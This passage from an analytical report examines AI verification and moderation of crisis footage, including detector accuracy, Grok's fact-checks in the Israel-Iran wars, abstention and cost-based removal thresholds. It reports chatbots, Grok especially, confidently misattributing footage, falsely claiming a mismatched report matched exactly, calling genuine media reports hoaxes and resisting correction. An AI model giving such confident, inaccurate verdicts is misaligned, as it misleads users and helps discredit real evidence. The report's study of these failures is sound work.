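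With those figures and a base rate of 10%, about 21% of the dedicated detectors' flags would be right, compared with 81% of Gemini's. At a base rate of 2%, most of Gemini's flags would also be wrong. Gemini's lead may shrink when an event is new, since Yu and colleagues warn that the models may have already been exposed to some of the circulating images. Gemini also used clues from the surrounding post, and its catch rate fell from 78% to 60% on images where cropping removed that post.

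Compression destroys evidence for any system that examines the pixels, and even a perfect detector would leave the caption unchecked. Both limits apply to platforms too, though their detectors may be better than those available to researchers. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with a system that searches for outside evidence about an image and its text together. On one set of posts, the detectors scored 0.26 to 0.53 and the evidence-based system about 0.81, on a measure that combines precision with the share of false posts caught, where 1 is perfect. Adding the detectors' results to the evidence-based system lowered its score by 0.04 to 0.08, because it started to treat "unaltered" as a sign that the claim was true and "altered" as a sign that it was false.

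### Grok as a verifier in two wars

A chatbot with web access can in principle combine all of this evidence by reading the caption, searching for earlier reports and comparing the buildings. Grok, the chatbot built into X, provides the largest public record of a system attempting this during a war. Users tag it under a post, often asking "is this true?", and it replies publicly within seconds. Its replies do not remove posts, but they show what might happen if a platform let such a model make that decision.

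DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025, during the first days of the conflict. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation, used GPT-4.1 to help classify the posts and identified nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

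The researchers then examined one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 answers. Before a community note appeared under the post, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the video, though it still called the footage real in some replies.

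One airport video is not enough to estimate an overall error rate, but the video was the same each time, so the contradictory answers came from the wording of the question or from chance. DFRLab also found that searching the news can mislead a chatbot. When users asked about a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate reports of Iranian strikes as evidence that the video was real.

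The same errors recurred in the 2026 war, this time with real footage as well. Grok first attributed the Minab video to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video, then replied that the two matched exactly, down to a silver car. It told other users that the video came from Kabul in 2021, and later told some that it was recent and from Minab. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents all three answers, which Grok gave confidently within about a day.

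Grok made a similar mistake with a photograph of the bombed school. After Spain's public broadcaster RTVE and other news organisations published it, users accused them of spreading a fake, and Grok supported the accusation by wrongly saying the image was old. EBU reports that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting posts on X from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

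Grok also identified fake footage as real. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes an AI-generated video in which missiles rained down on a city and made no sound on impact. When asked in English, Grok incorrectly described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it incorrectly linked the same video to Gaza.

### Newer models with search

Some chatbots may be more reliable than others, and models have improved since these failures. In the Tow Center's 2025 test of seven chatbots on ten photographs by professional photojournalists, only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot misclassified at least one real photograph as AI-generated.

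The chatbots often failed to identify photographs partly because they mostly described the picture in words and then searched for those words. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with stored pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. GPT-5, which sometimes seemed to run a real image search, did best but still fully identified only slightly more than a quarter of the photographs.

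A trial by Full Fact, which began in February 2026, came closest to the conditions of the first hours. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. In one, Grok said a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia had happened in Tel Aviv. Several models gave correct answers once they could find the fact-check, but others did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

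Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. By then, though, Full Fact had published its articles online, where Gemini could find them. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts rather than the image files, which may well have made the task harder.

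Chatbots did better in a test of false stories from China, Iran and Russia. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. However, NewsGuard had already investigated the stories, some of which were months old, and in the first hours of a crisis there may be no investigation to find. Most breaking news has few reliable sources and many questionable ones, and NPR cites work by the researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often under those conditions.

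A platform can use a model with search to quickly apply a journalist's findings to every copy of a false claim. The model is much less dependable when it has to check the footage itself, although it can still help. Bellingcat found that some ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at working out where photographs had been taken, and investigators use them to read blurred signs or notice building styles. A person can check such clues before relying on them.

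### How fakes help people deny real events

Believable fakes make it easier for a government or its supporters to dismiss a damaging authentic video by claiming that AI made it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The denial works if it leaves enough doubt that people stop treating the video as evidence, even if it does not convince them that the video is fake.

In March 2026 an X account accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated image of a huge crowd in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken the photo. After the Minab strike, some users spread the claim that the footage was propaganda and no strike had occurred. WITNESS says people have dismissed authentic records of civilian casualties as fabricated, while AI-generated footage gets hundreds of millions of views.

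Honest doubt about real footage makes these denials easier. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers labelled real clips of crises and other major events as AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgments. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a random sample of 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026 to verify posts. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51% true. Grok makes errors, but a second AI system agreed with most of a sample of its ratings. If the figure is roughly right, the posts people doubted were about as likely to be accurate as false.

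An automated verdict can make a denial seem authoritative. In August 2025 Grok wrongly identified an AFP photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza as a 2018 image from Yemen. A French lawmaker who had shared the picture was then publicly accused of spreading disinformation. Each of the detector's 490 wrong flags in the earlier example could likewise help someone discredit a real record if a platform displayed the flag as a finding.

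### Answering "unknown"

A system that must call every video real or fake will guess when the evidence is weak, so it makes sense to allow a third answer, "unknown", whenever a wrong verdict would do more harm than no verdict. If a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as no verdict, the system should give one only when it is at least 90% sure. Below that level, the expected harm from error is greater than the harm from withholding an answer. The flagged video from a renamed account, which has an 88% probability of being fake, would therefore remain "unknown".

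Chatbots rarely say unprompted that they cannot tell whether footage is authentic. In the Sora tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not detect AI-generated content in only 2.5% of cases, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. Wack and Warren found that Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts it answered about and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%. Many of the posts it answered about concerned settled matters, so a low rate of refusal is not in itself a fault. One explanation, from OpenAI research cited by RTÉ, is that training rewards a model more for guessing than for admitting that it does not know.

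Chatbots can nevertheless abstain. In June 2025 a viral post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify this. During the same war, NPR (2025) asked several chatbots about an image that was not from the conflict. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it was not from the conflict but attributed it to the wrong military operations, while Claude said it could not authenticate the image.

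Detectors can also abstain if their confidence falls when they are likely to be wrong. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that a combination of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. These images were significantly more compressed than the rest, and the system's confidence was low for most of them. A platform could send low-confidence cases for more checks instead of acting on them. But low confidence is not a dependable warning, since the same system made errors with high confidence in a separate test of induced abstention.

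The status "unknown" is more useful when it is recorded separately for each question. A record might show that the system found no earlier copy, that the building matches satellite images of Minab, and that nobody has confirmed the date, so staff know what to look for next. The platform does not have to publish this status. A public "unverified" tag on a genuine video could add to the liar's dividend, particularly if most footage from a war carries one.

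### Revising the answer as evidence arrives

The system should keep updating its estimate after the first answer. Suppose a video is captioned as a strike on a school, and half of such captions turn out to be true (all the numbers here are invented). A search finds no earlier copy, which happens with 90% of the true posts and 40% of the false ones. The probability that the caption is true rises from 50% to 69%, so the answer is still "unknown". An hour later, someone matches the building to satellite images. If 80% of true posts and 4% of false ones would pass that check, the probability rises to about 98%, which is enough for a verdict. If a copy from the previous year then turns up, the caption must be false, regardless of the earlier estimate.

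The system has to store the reasons for its answer and recheck that answer when one of them changes. It also has to judge whether new evidence is independent. Otherwise, a chatbot can repeat users' false claim as a finding, which users then cite as proof, as happened with Grok's errors over Minab. A hundred posts that rely on one wrong answer should not raise the estimate.

Grok has been inconsistent in revising its answers. It began citing the community note on the fake airport video within about a minute of the earliest known sighting of the note. In March 2026, however, it identified a real video of fires along a street in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. It repeated the error even after users sent it footage of the wildfire for comparison and Bier told it to revise its answer in line with a community note.

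A correction may not reach the people who saw the first answer. Journalists at the Spanish news agency EFE protested after Grok wrongly attributed their video of the Minab school to Kabul. Ara (2026) observed that the admission of the error did not go viral, while the false verification was still circulating. A platform that gives automated verdicts therefore needs to record where each one appears, so that it can replace any that prove wrong and notify the people who received them.

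## Weighing a false removal against letting a post spread

Suppose a platform estimates that a video of a burst dam has a 30% chance of being false. The platform can't decide what to do from that estimate alone, because the two possible mistakes harm different people in different ways. Leaving up a false video may cause people to flee into danger for no reason, while removing a true one may deprive people living below the dam of their warning.

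### What false alarms cost

On 30 November 2025, two days after Cyclone Ditwah struck Sri Lanka, posts claiming that the Kotmale dam had breached went viral. Thotawatte (2025), in *Public panic, mass displacement and criminal culpability*, reports that hundreds of people around the town of Gampola left their homes in fear. One young man's grandfather woke the family around midnight, shouting that the dam was cracking, and about 40 vehicles sped past while they stood outside. When the young man rang the police, they told him the rumour was false and thieves were using the panic as cover for robberies. Another resident said several people ended up in hospital. The police knew of no deaths directly caused by the panic.

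The rumour also harmed people who may never have seen the posts. Hundreds of callers tied up the hotline of the Disaster Management Centre, which was coordinating the response, and nobody can count the urgent calls that failed to get through. An official at the centre worried about callers whose phones might die while they waited. The Red Cross said that some residents had moved to unsafe places and others had ignored official warnings out of confusion and mistrust.

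The rumour was believable because the reservoir was slightly above its spill level and operators were releasing water, as Zira Daily's *DMC Dismisses Social Media Rumors of Dam Breaches* reported. Officials corrected it by the early hours of 1 December, after many people had fled. In Vietnam, a similar rumour about the Ban Ve dam sent people hurrying to higher ground with their children and belongings. Many fell or exhausted themselves on the way, according to Lao Dong's *People panic because of rumors of dam failure*.

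Fake calls for rescue draw help away from people who need it. After the earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, some rescue teams responded to false posts and found nobody to rescue, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025). About 5% of the residents surveyed, and 32.6% of people who had been staying in the area temporarily, said that uncertain information had caused them harm or inconvenience. The Japan Times (2024) reported that police arrested a man from another region who had allegedly posed as a victim on X a few hours after the earthquake. He said he had wanted a lot of responses.

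### What lost warnings cost

Most calls for rescue after the Noto earthquake appear to have been genuine. The same ministry's *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) reports that a system analysing a tenth of Japanese posts on X found 1,091 requests for rescue in the first 24 hours and estimated that 104 of them, or 9.5%, were false. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, it had classified only one of 573 as false. These are rough estimates, based on signs such as addresses that do not exist. But if they are about right, a platform that removed all the Noto requests would have hidden more than nine genuine ones for each false one.

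Platforms sometimes remove real warnings. In the summer of 2024, Facebook took down posts about wildfires as spam, many of which linked to official agencies or the alert app Watch Duty. The Washington Post's *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024) documents more than 40 examples, from at least 20 fires and a hurricane. On 3 September, a volunteer who runs a Facebook group with 37,000 members in northern California posted evacuation information about a new fire. About half an hour later, frightened residents were asking her which neighbourhoods were in danger, and some said the county's own alerts were not working well. She found that her post had disappeared, and 35 minutes had passed by the time she published a replacement.

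Removals can also stop people from posting in the next emergency. A manager at the American Red Cross had several posts removed during Hurricane Debby and then stopped sharing useful information in emergencies because she feared losing her page. Records of removals and appeals don't show this harm because the posts were never written.

A true warning matters most when the authorities are wrong. Villagers near the Alau dam in north-eastern Nigeria had told officials for years that it was failing, according to The Star's *Nigeria’s damned dam* (2024). On 6 September 2024 a senior state official visited the dam and dismissed the rumour that the nearby city of Maiduguri would flood. The newspaper Premium Times found that state inspectors had just rated the dam "good". The dam collapsed on 10 September, and 37 people had died by 19 September, according to government figures. The official's statement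 had also circulated on Facebook, and residents told DUBAWA, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, that the statement had persuaded them not to move their belongings.

The officials were responsible for the failure in Maiduguri, but a platform that treated their denial as fact would have removed the villagers' accurate warnings and left up the false reassurance. Even after the flood, the authorities disagreed about the facts. Vanguard's *‘No dam collapsed,’ FG explains Maiduguri flood* (2024) quotes the federal water minister saying on 13 September that the dam was intact and that a river had overflowed.

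### Rating how severe a false claim is

A false claim can be nearly harmless, or even useful. On 27 September 2024, as the remnants of Hurricane Helene flooded eastern Tennessee, the mayor of Cocke County announced that Walters Dam had suffered a "catastrophic failure". The state's emergency agency also issued urgent warnings, according to WBIR's *Cocke Co. leaders investigating false report that Walters Dam had failed*. About an hour later, the agency relayed word from the dam's owner that the dam had not failed, but the agency and the mayor stood by the evacuation order, WVLT's *TEMA* (2024) reported. In the University of Tennessee's *When the Waters Rose*, the mayor credits the mistaken report and the quick evacuation with saving lives. He has an obvious interest in seeing it that way, but the flooding along the river was severe.

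The harm a false post can do also depends on when it spreads. PolitiFact investigated a Facebook post from January 2025 with a video that falsely claimed to show a North Carolina dam breaking during the same storm. More than three months after the flood, the video could still mislead people, but it could hardly make anyone flee.

Fact-checkers and platforms cannot examine every false claim in a disaster, so they need a way to rank them. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) rates each claim on how likely people are to believe it and how much harm would follow if they did. A false report that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World is believable but would change few people's behaviour. A claim that the storm had exposed tunnels used for human trafficking could do harm if people believed it, but most people would not believe it. The highest category is for claims that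 are both believable and harmful, such as the false claim that survivors would have to repay $750 in federal aid, which could stop people from applying.

To test the method, the researchers took 911 Reddit posts about the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton and the 2025 California wildfires that earlier projects had labelled as false information. GPT-5.1 split the posts into separate claims, searched for evidence and kept 1,471 claims that it judged false. Three trained annotators then checked a sample of 600 and agreed with the model on 98–99% of them. They also rated each claim high or low for harmfulness and believability. All three gave the same harmfulness rating to 82% of the hurricane claims and 76% of the wildfire claims, and they agreed about as often on believability.

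Given a few human-rated examples, GPT-5.1 matched the annotators' majority on both believability and harmfulness for 67% of the claims. The smaller open model Qwen3-32B did so for 54%, and older classifiers trained on the ratings did so for 36–39%. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority much more often on believability (91%) than on harmfulness (72%). Its ratings are good enough to help order a queue, but it would put about a third of the claims in the wrong category.

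The method also assumes that somebody already knows the claim is false. GPT-5.1 searched the web long after the disasters, when much of the evidence was online. In the first hours, a severity rating is harder to use because the features that make a false claim severe also make a true one valuable. For example, people would readily believe a report that a dam had burst and act on it at once, which makes the report dangerous if it is false but saves lives if it is true. A high rating is therefore a good reason to check a post quickly, but not to remove it without further evidence.

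### The threshold for removal

A rule for this trade-off needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the post is false. C_removal is the extra harm from removing a true post instead of leaving it up, such as a lost warning or a witness who stops posting. C_spread is the extra harm from leaving up a false post instead of removing it, such as injuries in a panic or a hotline that nobody can reach.

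If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake only when the post is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_removal. If it leaves the post up, it makes a mistake only when the post is false, and the expected cost is p × C_spread. Removal has the lower expected cost when p × C_spread is greater than (1 − p) × C_removal. Rearranging gives the rule:

p > C_removal / (C_removal + C_spread)

The threshold is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 when a false removal is nine times as bad as a missed post. When a missed post is three times as bad as a false removal, the threshold falls to 0.25, so the platform should remove some posts that are probably true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of the rule and gives a parallel from banking. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving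 a fraudulent one would cost it much more than refusing a legitimate one.

For the rescue requests after the Noto earthquake, the probability p that a post was fake was about 0.095 if nothing else was known about it. Removing them all would have made sense only if leaving up a fake did more than nine times as much harm as hiding a genuine call for help. Hiding a genuine call is far more likely to be the more harmful mistake, since it may lead to a death, while a fake wastes a rescue team's time. A nonexistent address in a post would raise p for that post and could justify removing it.

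The harm from a wrong decision depends on the place as well as the post. A disinformation researcher told Thotawatte that official messages about the cyclone in Sri Lanka were mostly in Sinhala, which left Tamil speakers with less information. Removing a true warning in Tamil would therefore probably have done more harm than removing the same warning in Sinhala. A platform that uses one threshold for both languages implicitly assumes the harm is the same.

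The rule also works only if both costs are positive. If a false report leads people away from a real flood, as the mayor believed the Walters Dam report had done, C_spread is negative, and removing the report makes things worse even when the platform is certain it is false.

### A worked example: the dam video

Villagers in the Indian district of Bhupalpally began packing to leave after an old clip from elsewhere circulated as footage of a breached reservoir bank, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Flood Video Leads to Panic in Bhupalpally District*. Suppose that a platform cannot yet tell whether a similar video is real, and that in the next hour the video will get 12,000 views if left alone, 3,000 if demoted and none if removed.

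This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units. If the video is false, the harm equals the square of the number of views in thousands. If it is true, the loss is 4 for every thousand views withheld, because people who would have seen the video miss the warning.

| | Leave alone | Demote | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views in the next hour (thousands) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Harm if the video is false | 144 | 9 | 0 |
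| Loss if the video is true | 0 | 36 | 48 |
| Expected cost when p = 0.3 | 43.2 | 27.9 | 33.6 |

If there is a 30% chance that the video is false, the expected harm from demoting it is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 36 = 27.9, which is less than from leaving it alone or removing it. For any probability p that the video is false, the expected harm is 144p for leaving it alone, 36 − 27p for demoting it and 48 − 48p for removing it. Leaving it alone is best when p is below about 0.21, demoting it is best from there to about 0.57, and removing it is best above that. If the platform could only leave or remove the video, the threshold would be 48 / (48 + 144) = 0.25. Demotion therefore replaces some decisions to leave the video alone and many more to remove it.

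This result depends on harm growing faster than the audience, and there is some reason to expect that in a panic. A road or an emergency hotline can handle a few extra people, but once it is full, each additional person delays everyone else. People may also find a rumour more convincing when they hear it from several neighbours.

If harm were proportional to views, demotion would never be strictly the best choice. Suppose each thousand views did 12 units of harm, so that 12,000 views still did 144. The demoted video gets a quarter of the original views, so it does a quarter of the harm if false and loses three-quarters of the warnings if true. Its expected loss is always a quarter of the loss from leaving the video alone plus three-quarters of the loss from removing it, and this weighted average cannot be lower than both. At p = 0.3, the expected loss would be 43.2 for leaving the video alone,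 36.0 for demoting it, and 33.6 for removing it.

Demotion looks even worse if most of the harm comes from the first few viewers. In Gampola the young man heard the rumour from his grandfather, and a motorcyclist rode through warning others. Once a rumour spreads by word of mouth, reducing its views online may achieve little. A platform that demotes every doubtful post assumes that fewer views mean less panic, which could be wrong if one frightened person in each street is enough to spread the rumour.

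### What waiting for evidence is worth

At p = 0.3, even the best choice has an expected loss of 27.9, all of it because the platform does not know whether the dam has burst. If it knew immediately, it would leave a true video up and remove a false one, with no loss in either case. In this example, evidence can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 27.9.

The platform has to decide what to do with the video while it waits for evidence. Suppose the dam's operator will give a reliable answer in 15 minutes, and that views arrive evenly over the hour. If the platform leaves the video up for those 15 minutes, it gets 3,000 views, which do 9 units of harm if the video is false. The expected harm is 2.7 units, compared with about 6.5 if the platform demotes the video and 8.4 if it removes it. If the answer takes 45 minutes, the expected harm is 24.3 units for leaving the video up, 20.4 for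 demoting it and 25.2 for removing it. Demoting the video becomes better than leaving it up when the wait is longer than about 37 minutes.

A short wait favours leaving the video up because a small audience does little harm when harm grows with the square of views. The calculation also assumes that a warning is equally useful at any point in the hour, but a real warning can become useless before the hour ends. The Cocke County mayor believed that water from Walters Dam would wipe out the community of Hartford within 30 minutes. The correction came after about an hour. If the dam had failed, a platform that hid the warning until the dam's owner replied would have restored it too late for Hartford.

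The answer may also be wrong. Suppose officials deny 95% of false rumours about dams, but also 40% of true ones, whether from ignorance or to avoid alarm. Their denial would raise the probability that the video is false from 30% to only about 50%, and demotion would still be the best choice. If they denied just 5% of true rumours, the probability would rise to about 89% and the platform should remove the video. A platform therefore needs to know how often an official source has been wrong before. Even an inspection of the site can mislead, as it did at the Alau dam.

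Higher stakes make checking more valuable even when they do not change the threshold. If a false removal and a missed falsehood each did ten times as much harm, the threshold would still be 0.25, but the value of knowing the truth immediately would rise from 27.9 to 279. In the first hours, staff can therefore best use a severity rating to choose which doubtful post to investigate first, although they cannot use it to decide whether to remove the post.

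### One mistake repeated across thousands of posts

When a matching bank or classifier repeats one mistake across many posts, the result is usually worse than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 unrelated posts, and each removal has a 10% chance of being wrong. It will wrongly remove about 100 posts, on various subjects and from various places. Suppose instead that the 1,000 posts are copies of one warning, all removed by a single decision. There is a 90% chance that no removal is wrong and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still 100 wrong removals, but in the bad case the warning disappears. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong removals, the expected harm is about ten times as high for the copies as for the unrelated posts.

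The harm from a false removal depends partly on how many alternatives remain. If a platform wrongly removes one of ten witnesses' videos of a fire, people can still watch the other nine, but if it removes all ten for the same reason, there may be nothing left. The wildfire posts that Facebook treated as spam came from volunteers, fire departments, news stations and charities, so people who lost one source often risked losing the others too. Users told The Washington Post that something on the platform had changed that June, and Facebook said it was investigating.

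Repeated false removals can also get people banned. During the war in Gaza in 2023, Meta used matching banks to remove every copy of videos that its specialists had found to break the rules. It withheld the usual account penalties for these removals because people who shared several of the videos could have lost access. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, the Oversight Board said that withholding penalties helps but is not enough to protect people's ability to share critical information.

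Correcting the original decision can correct every copy, but the mistake continues until someone corrects the bank, as with the Colombian cartoon at Meta. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence and spend more time checking before banking an item than before removing a single post. An hour of a specialist's time is worth spending on a decision that will apply to 10,000 posts, even if it may be too much for one post with 200 views.

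### The human-rights test

The Oversight Board does not calculate expected costs. It uses a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states. Meta has voluntarily committed itself to respect human rights, so the Board asks whether the company's restrictions on speech would pass the same test. A restriction must satisfy three conditions:

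- **Legality:** the rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and it does not give the people enforcing it unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves one of the purposes the treaty allows, such as protecting the safety or rights of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction can achieve its purpose, is the least intrusive measure that would do so, and is not excessive for the interest it protects.

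For the dam video, Meta could cite its published rule on imminent physical harm, which also covers "unverifiable rumors" and so doesn't require proof that a rumour is false. But the rule depends on expert partners having identified the danger, and the Oversight Board has criticised Meta for not making clear to users how much it depends on them. Preventing deaths in a stampede is a legitimate aim, but before removing the video, Meta would have to show that a label or a demotion would not be enough.

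The Oversight Board applied the test to genuine footage in its Al-Shifa decision. In November 2023, Meta's software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, and automatically rejected the user's appeal. The Board accepted that rules on graphic content can legitimately protect the privacy of the people shown and the health of children who might see it. But it found removal unnecessary because a warning screen and an age limit would achieve this. Meta restored the video but excluded it from recommendations to adults, which the Board found disproportionate because of the public's strong interest in possible abuses. The Board added that removing such footage can block information people need for their safety.

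Comparing the expected harms gives much the same result. Nobody disputed that the video was real, so p was close to zero and every withheld view was a loss. The warning screen dealt with the remaining harm, which was distress.

The two approaches differ most over posts that are certainly false. Under the threshold rule, such a post (p = 1) should be removed if it does any harm at all. That is not enough under the human-rights test, because the Board holds that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech. The Board therefore wanted a label on the fake video of Haifa and did not ask Meta to remove it for being false.

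The rule can allow for this by adding a fixed penalty, k, to every removal, whether the post is true or false, to represent the value of letting people speak and the danger of giving a company the power to decide what is true. The threshold then becomes (C_removal + k) / (C_removal + C_spread). If k is as large as C_spread, the threshold reaches 1 and the platform never removes the post, however sure it is that the post is false. In the dam example, a k of 20 would raise the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.35.

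The human-rights test does not say how sure a platform must be before it acts, and the Board usually considers a case weeks or months later, when more of the facts are known. It is also hard to tell which measure is "least intrusive" without estimating how well each would work. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that platforms need both proportionality and probability. They should weigh speech against other interests, accept that no rule can be enforced perfectly, and decide openly which errors they prefer. Her example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Facebook's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scam advertisements for masks still got through. Even if the ban was right in principle, these errors might have made it do more harm than good.

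The test is probably better for writing rules and ruling out certain measures in advance, and the calculation for choosing among the permitted measures when nobody knows whether a post is true. For example, a platform could forbid removing genuine footage of possible war crimes when a warning screen would be enough, regardless of the estimated harms. It could then use probabilities to decide whether to demote an unverified video of a burst dam.

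### Whether such costs can be put in numbers

An obvious objection to this approach is that the harm of silencing a witness and the harm of someone being injured in a panic have no common unit. The numbers in the dam example are invented, and a platform's own numbers might not be much more reliable. A precise-looking formula could also make a political choice look technical.

Elkan points out that the harms in this rule need not be measured in money, and that multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision. To choose between leaving a post up and removing it, staff therefore need to judge only how many times worse one mistake is than the other. That is still a hard moral judgment, but emergency services make similar ones when they decide whether to evacuate a town on an uncertain report.

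A platform that removes posts automatically makes this judgment even if it never states it. Its software needs a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false removal and the harm of leaving a false post up. If the platform removes posts only when they are at least 95% likely to be false, it treats a false removal as 19 times as bad as leaving a false post up. If it lowers the threshold to 80%, the ratio falls to 4. If the platform states the ratio publicly, outsiders can at least ask why it changed.

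Rough numbers are sometimes enough to choose an action. Suppose critics of the dam example say that missing a true warning is twice as bad as the platform assumed, a loss of 8 per thousand views withheld. Demotion is then the best choice when p is between about 0.35 and 0.73, instead of between 0.21 and 0.57. Both sides should therefore agree to demote the video if p is 0.5, but not if p is 0.3, where the critics' figure makes it best to leave the video alone. Trying several values shows staff which decisions depend on the disputed number and need a closer look.

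A stronger version of the objection is that adding up harms lets small benefits to many people outweigh a severe loss to a few, and those few may be the same people each time, such as speakers of a language that the classifiers handle badly. Better estimates do not solve this, because the result can be unfair even when the total is correct. A platform can give more weight to severe losses or limit false removals for each language and region, but it then has to justify the weight or limit it chooses on moral grounds. People living below the dam are among those best placed to judge that justification, but they rarely have a say in where the threshold is set.

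## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

When software cannot decide what to do with a post, a platform can ask a person to review it. A crisis produces far more doubtful posts than people can review, so the platform has to choose which ones to send and in what order. A review is worth the time only if it could change what happens to the post, and it is worth more if many people are about to see the post.

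### Ranking posts by the harm a review prevents

Suppose a text post has a 90% probability of breaking a rule and gets 100 views a minute, while a video has a 30% probability and gets 2,000. Each minute of delay adds an expected 90 views of violating content from the text post and 600 from the video. If each takes a minute to review, the reviewer should start with the video, even though it probably doesn't break a rule.

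The order changes if the video takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing it first would leave the text post up for ten more minutes, adding 900 expected harmful views. Reviewing the text post first would leave the video up for one more minute, adding 600. The general rule is to multiply the probability of a violation by the views per minute, divide by the minutes a review takes, and start with the highest result. The text post scores 90 and the video 60. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the expected harm from each minute of waiting and μ is the number of reviews a person can finish per minute.

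A platform can also multiply the score by the severity of the suspected violation, since a view of a call to burn down a hostel does more harm than a view of an insult. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes such a measure, which Facebook called review value. It estimated the bad experiences a review would prevent, relative to the effort of reviewing.

Rankings like these measure only the harm from leaving a post up. If software has removed a witness's genuine video, the video gets no views and scores zero, no matter how bad the mistake was. To get such posts reviewed, a platform has to estimate the views they would have had, or set aside some of its reviewers' time for them.

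### When flags arrive faster than reviews

Suppose that after an attack, software flags 3,000 posts an hour and reviewers can handle 2,000. The backlog grows by 1,000 posts an hour and reaches 6,000 after six hours. If reviewers go in order of arrival, a post flagged at that point waits three hours. If a typical post's hourly views halve every hour, seven-eighths of its audience will have seen it by the time it is reviewed.

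Reviewers who took the newest posts first could check two-thirds of them almost immediately, but would never reach the rest. In any order, a third of the flagged posts would not get a timely review. Ranking by expected harm at least means that these are the posts where a review would have prevented the least harm. If flags fell to 1,500 an hour after the surge, clearing the backlog would take another 12 hours, and reviewers would spend much of that time on posts that hardly anyone still sees.

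Waits grow sharply even before flags exceed reviewers' capacity. Facebook's researchers found this using QUEST, a queue simulator that Makhijani and colleagues built. It replayed past review jobs using data on each post's views and each reviewer's working hours, languages and skills. Managers could then test a change to one part of the system without applying it to real posts.

In one test, a queue of posts was moved to a review centre in Texas. The reviewers' total working time stayed at 1,660 hours, but the work they did rose by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, or from 96.4% to 99.6% of the time available. This increased the average time from a post joining the queue to a decision about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

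Posts arrive in bursts, and reviewers need spare time to catch up after each one. Here, spare time had fallen from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to busy time divided by spare time, which predicts roughly a ninefold increase. A platform that keeps its reviewers almost fully occupied in ordinary weeks therefore has little capacity to handle even a small crisis.

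Facebook also used the simulator to test ways of moving posts on urgent subjects up the queue. One formula multiplied a post's predicted views by a bonus if classifiers labelled it as being about civic matters, health or COVID-19. With a bonus weight of about 4, the increase in reviewed posts on these subjects was at least half the largest increase that any weight could achieve, and overall coverage of widely seen posts fell only modestly. A platform could give a similar bonus to posts about a new war, once it has a classifier that recognises them.

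The size of the bonus matters because the rest of the queue still needs attention. If reviewers always start with the most important queue, they may never reach the others. The alternative is to reserve a share of their time for lower queues. In a test with three groups of queues, strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but a 60:40 split did better when there were more reviewers.

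These results are from 2021, and Meta's review system has changed a great deal since. To imitate a surge, the simulator drew more jobs from past data and kept their characteristics roughly the same. A real crisis brings unfamiliar posts that take longer to judge, so a plan that worked in the simulator could still fail in a real crisis.

### Deciding which posts join the queue

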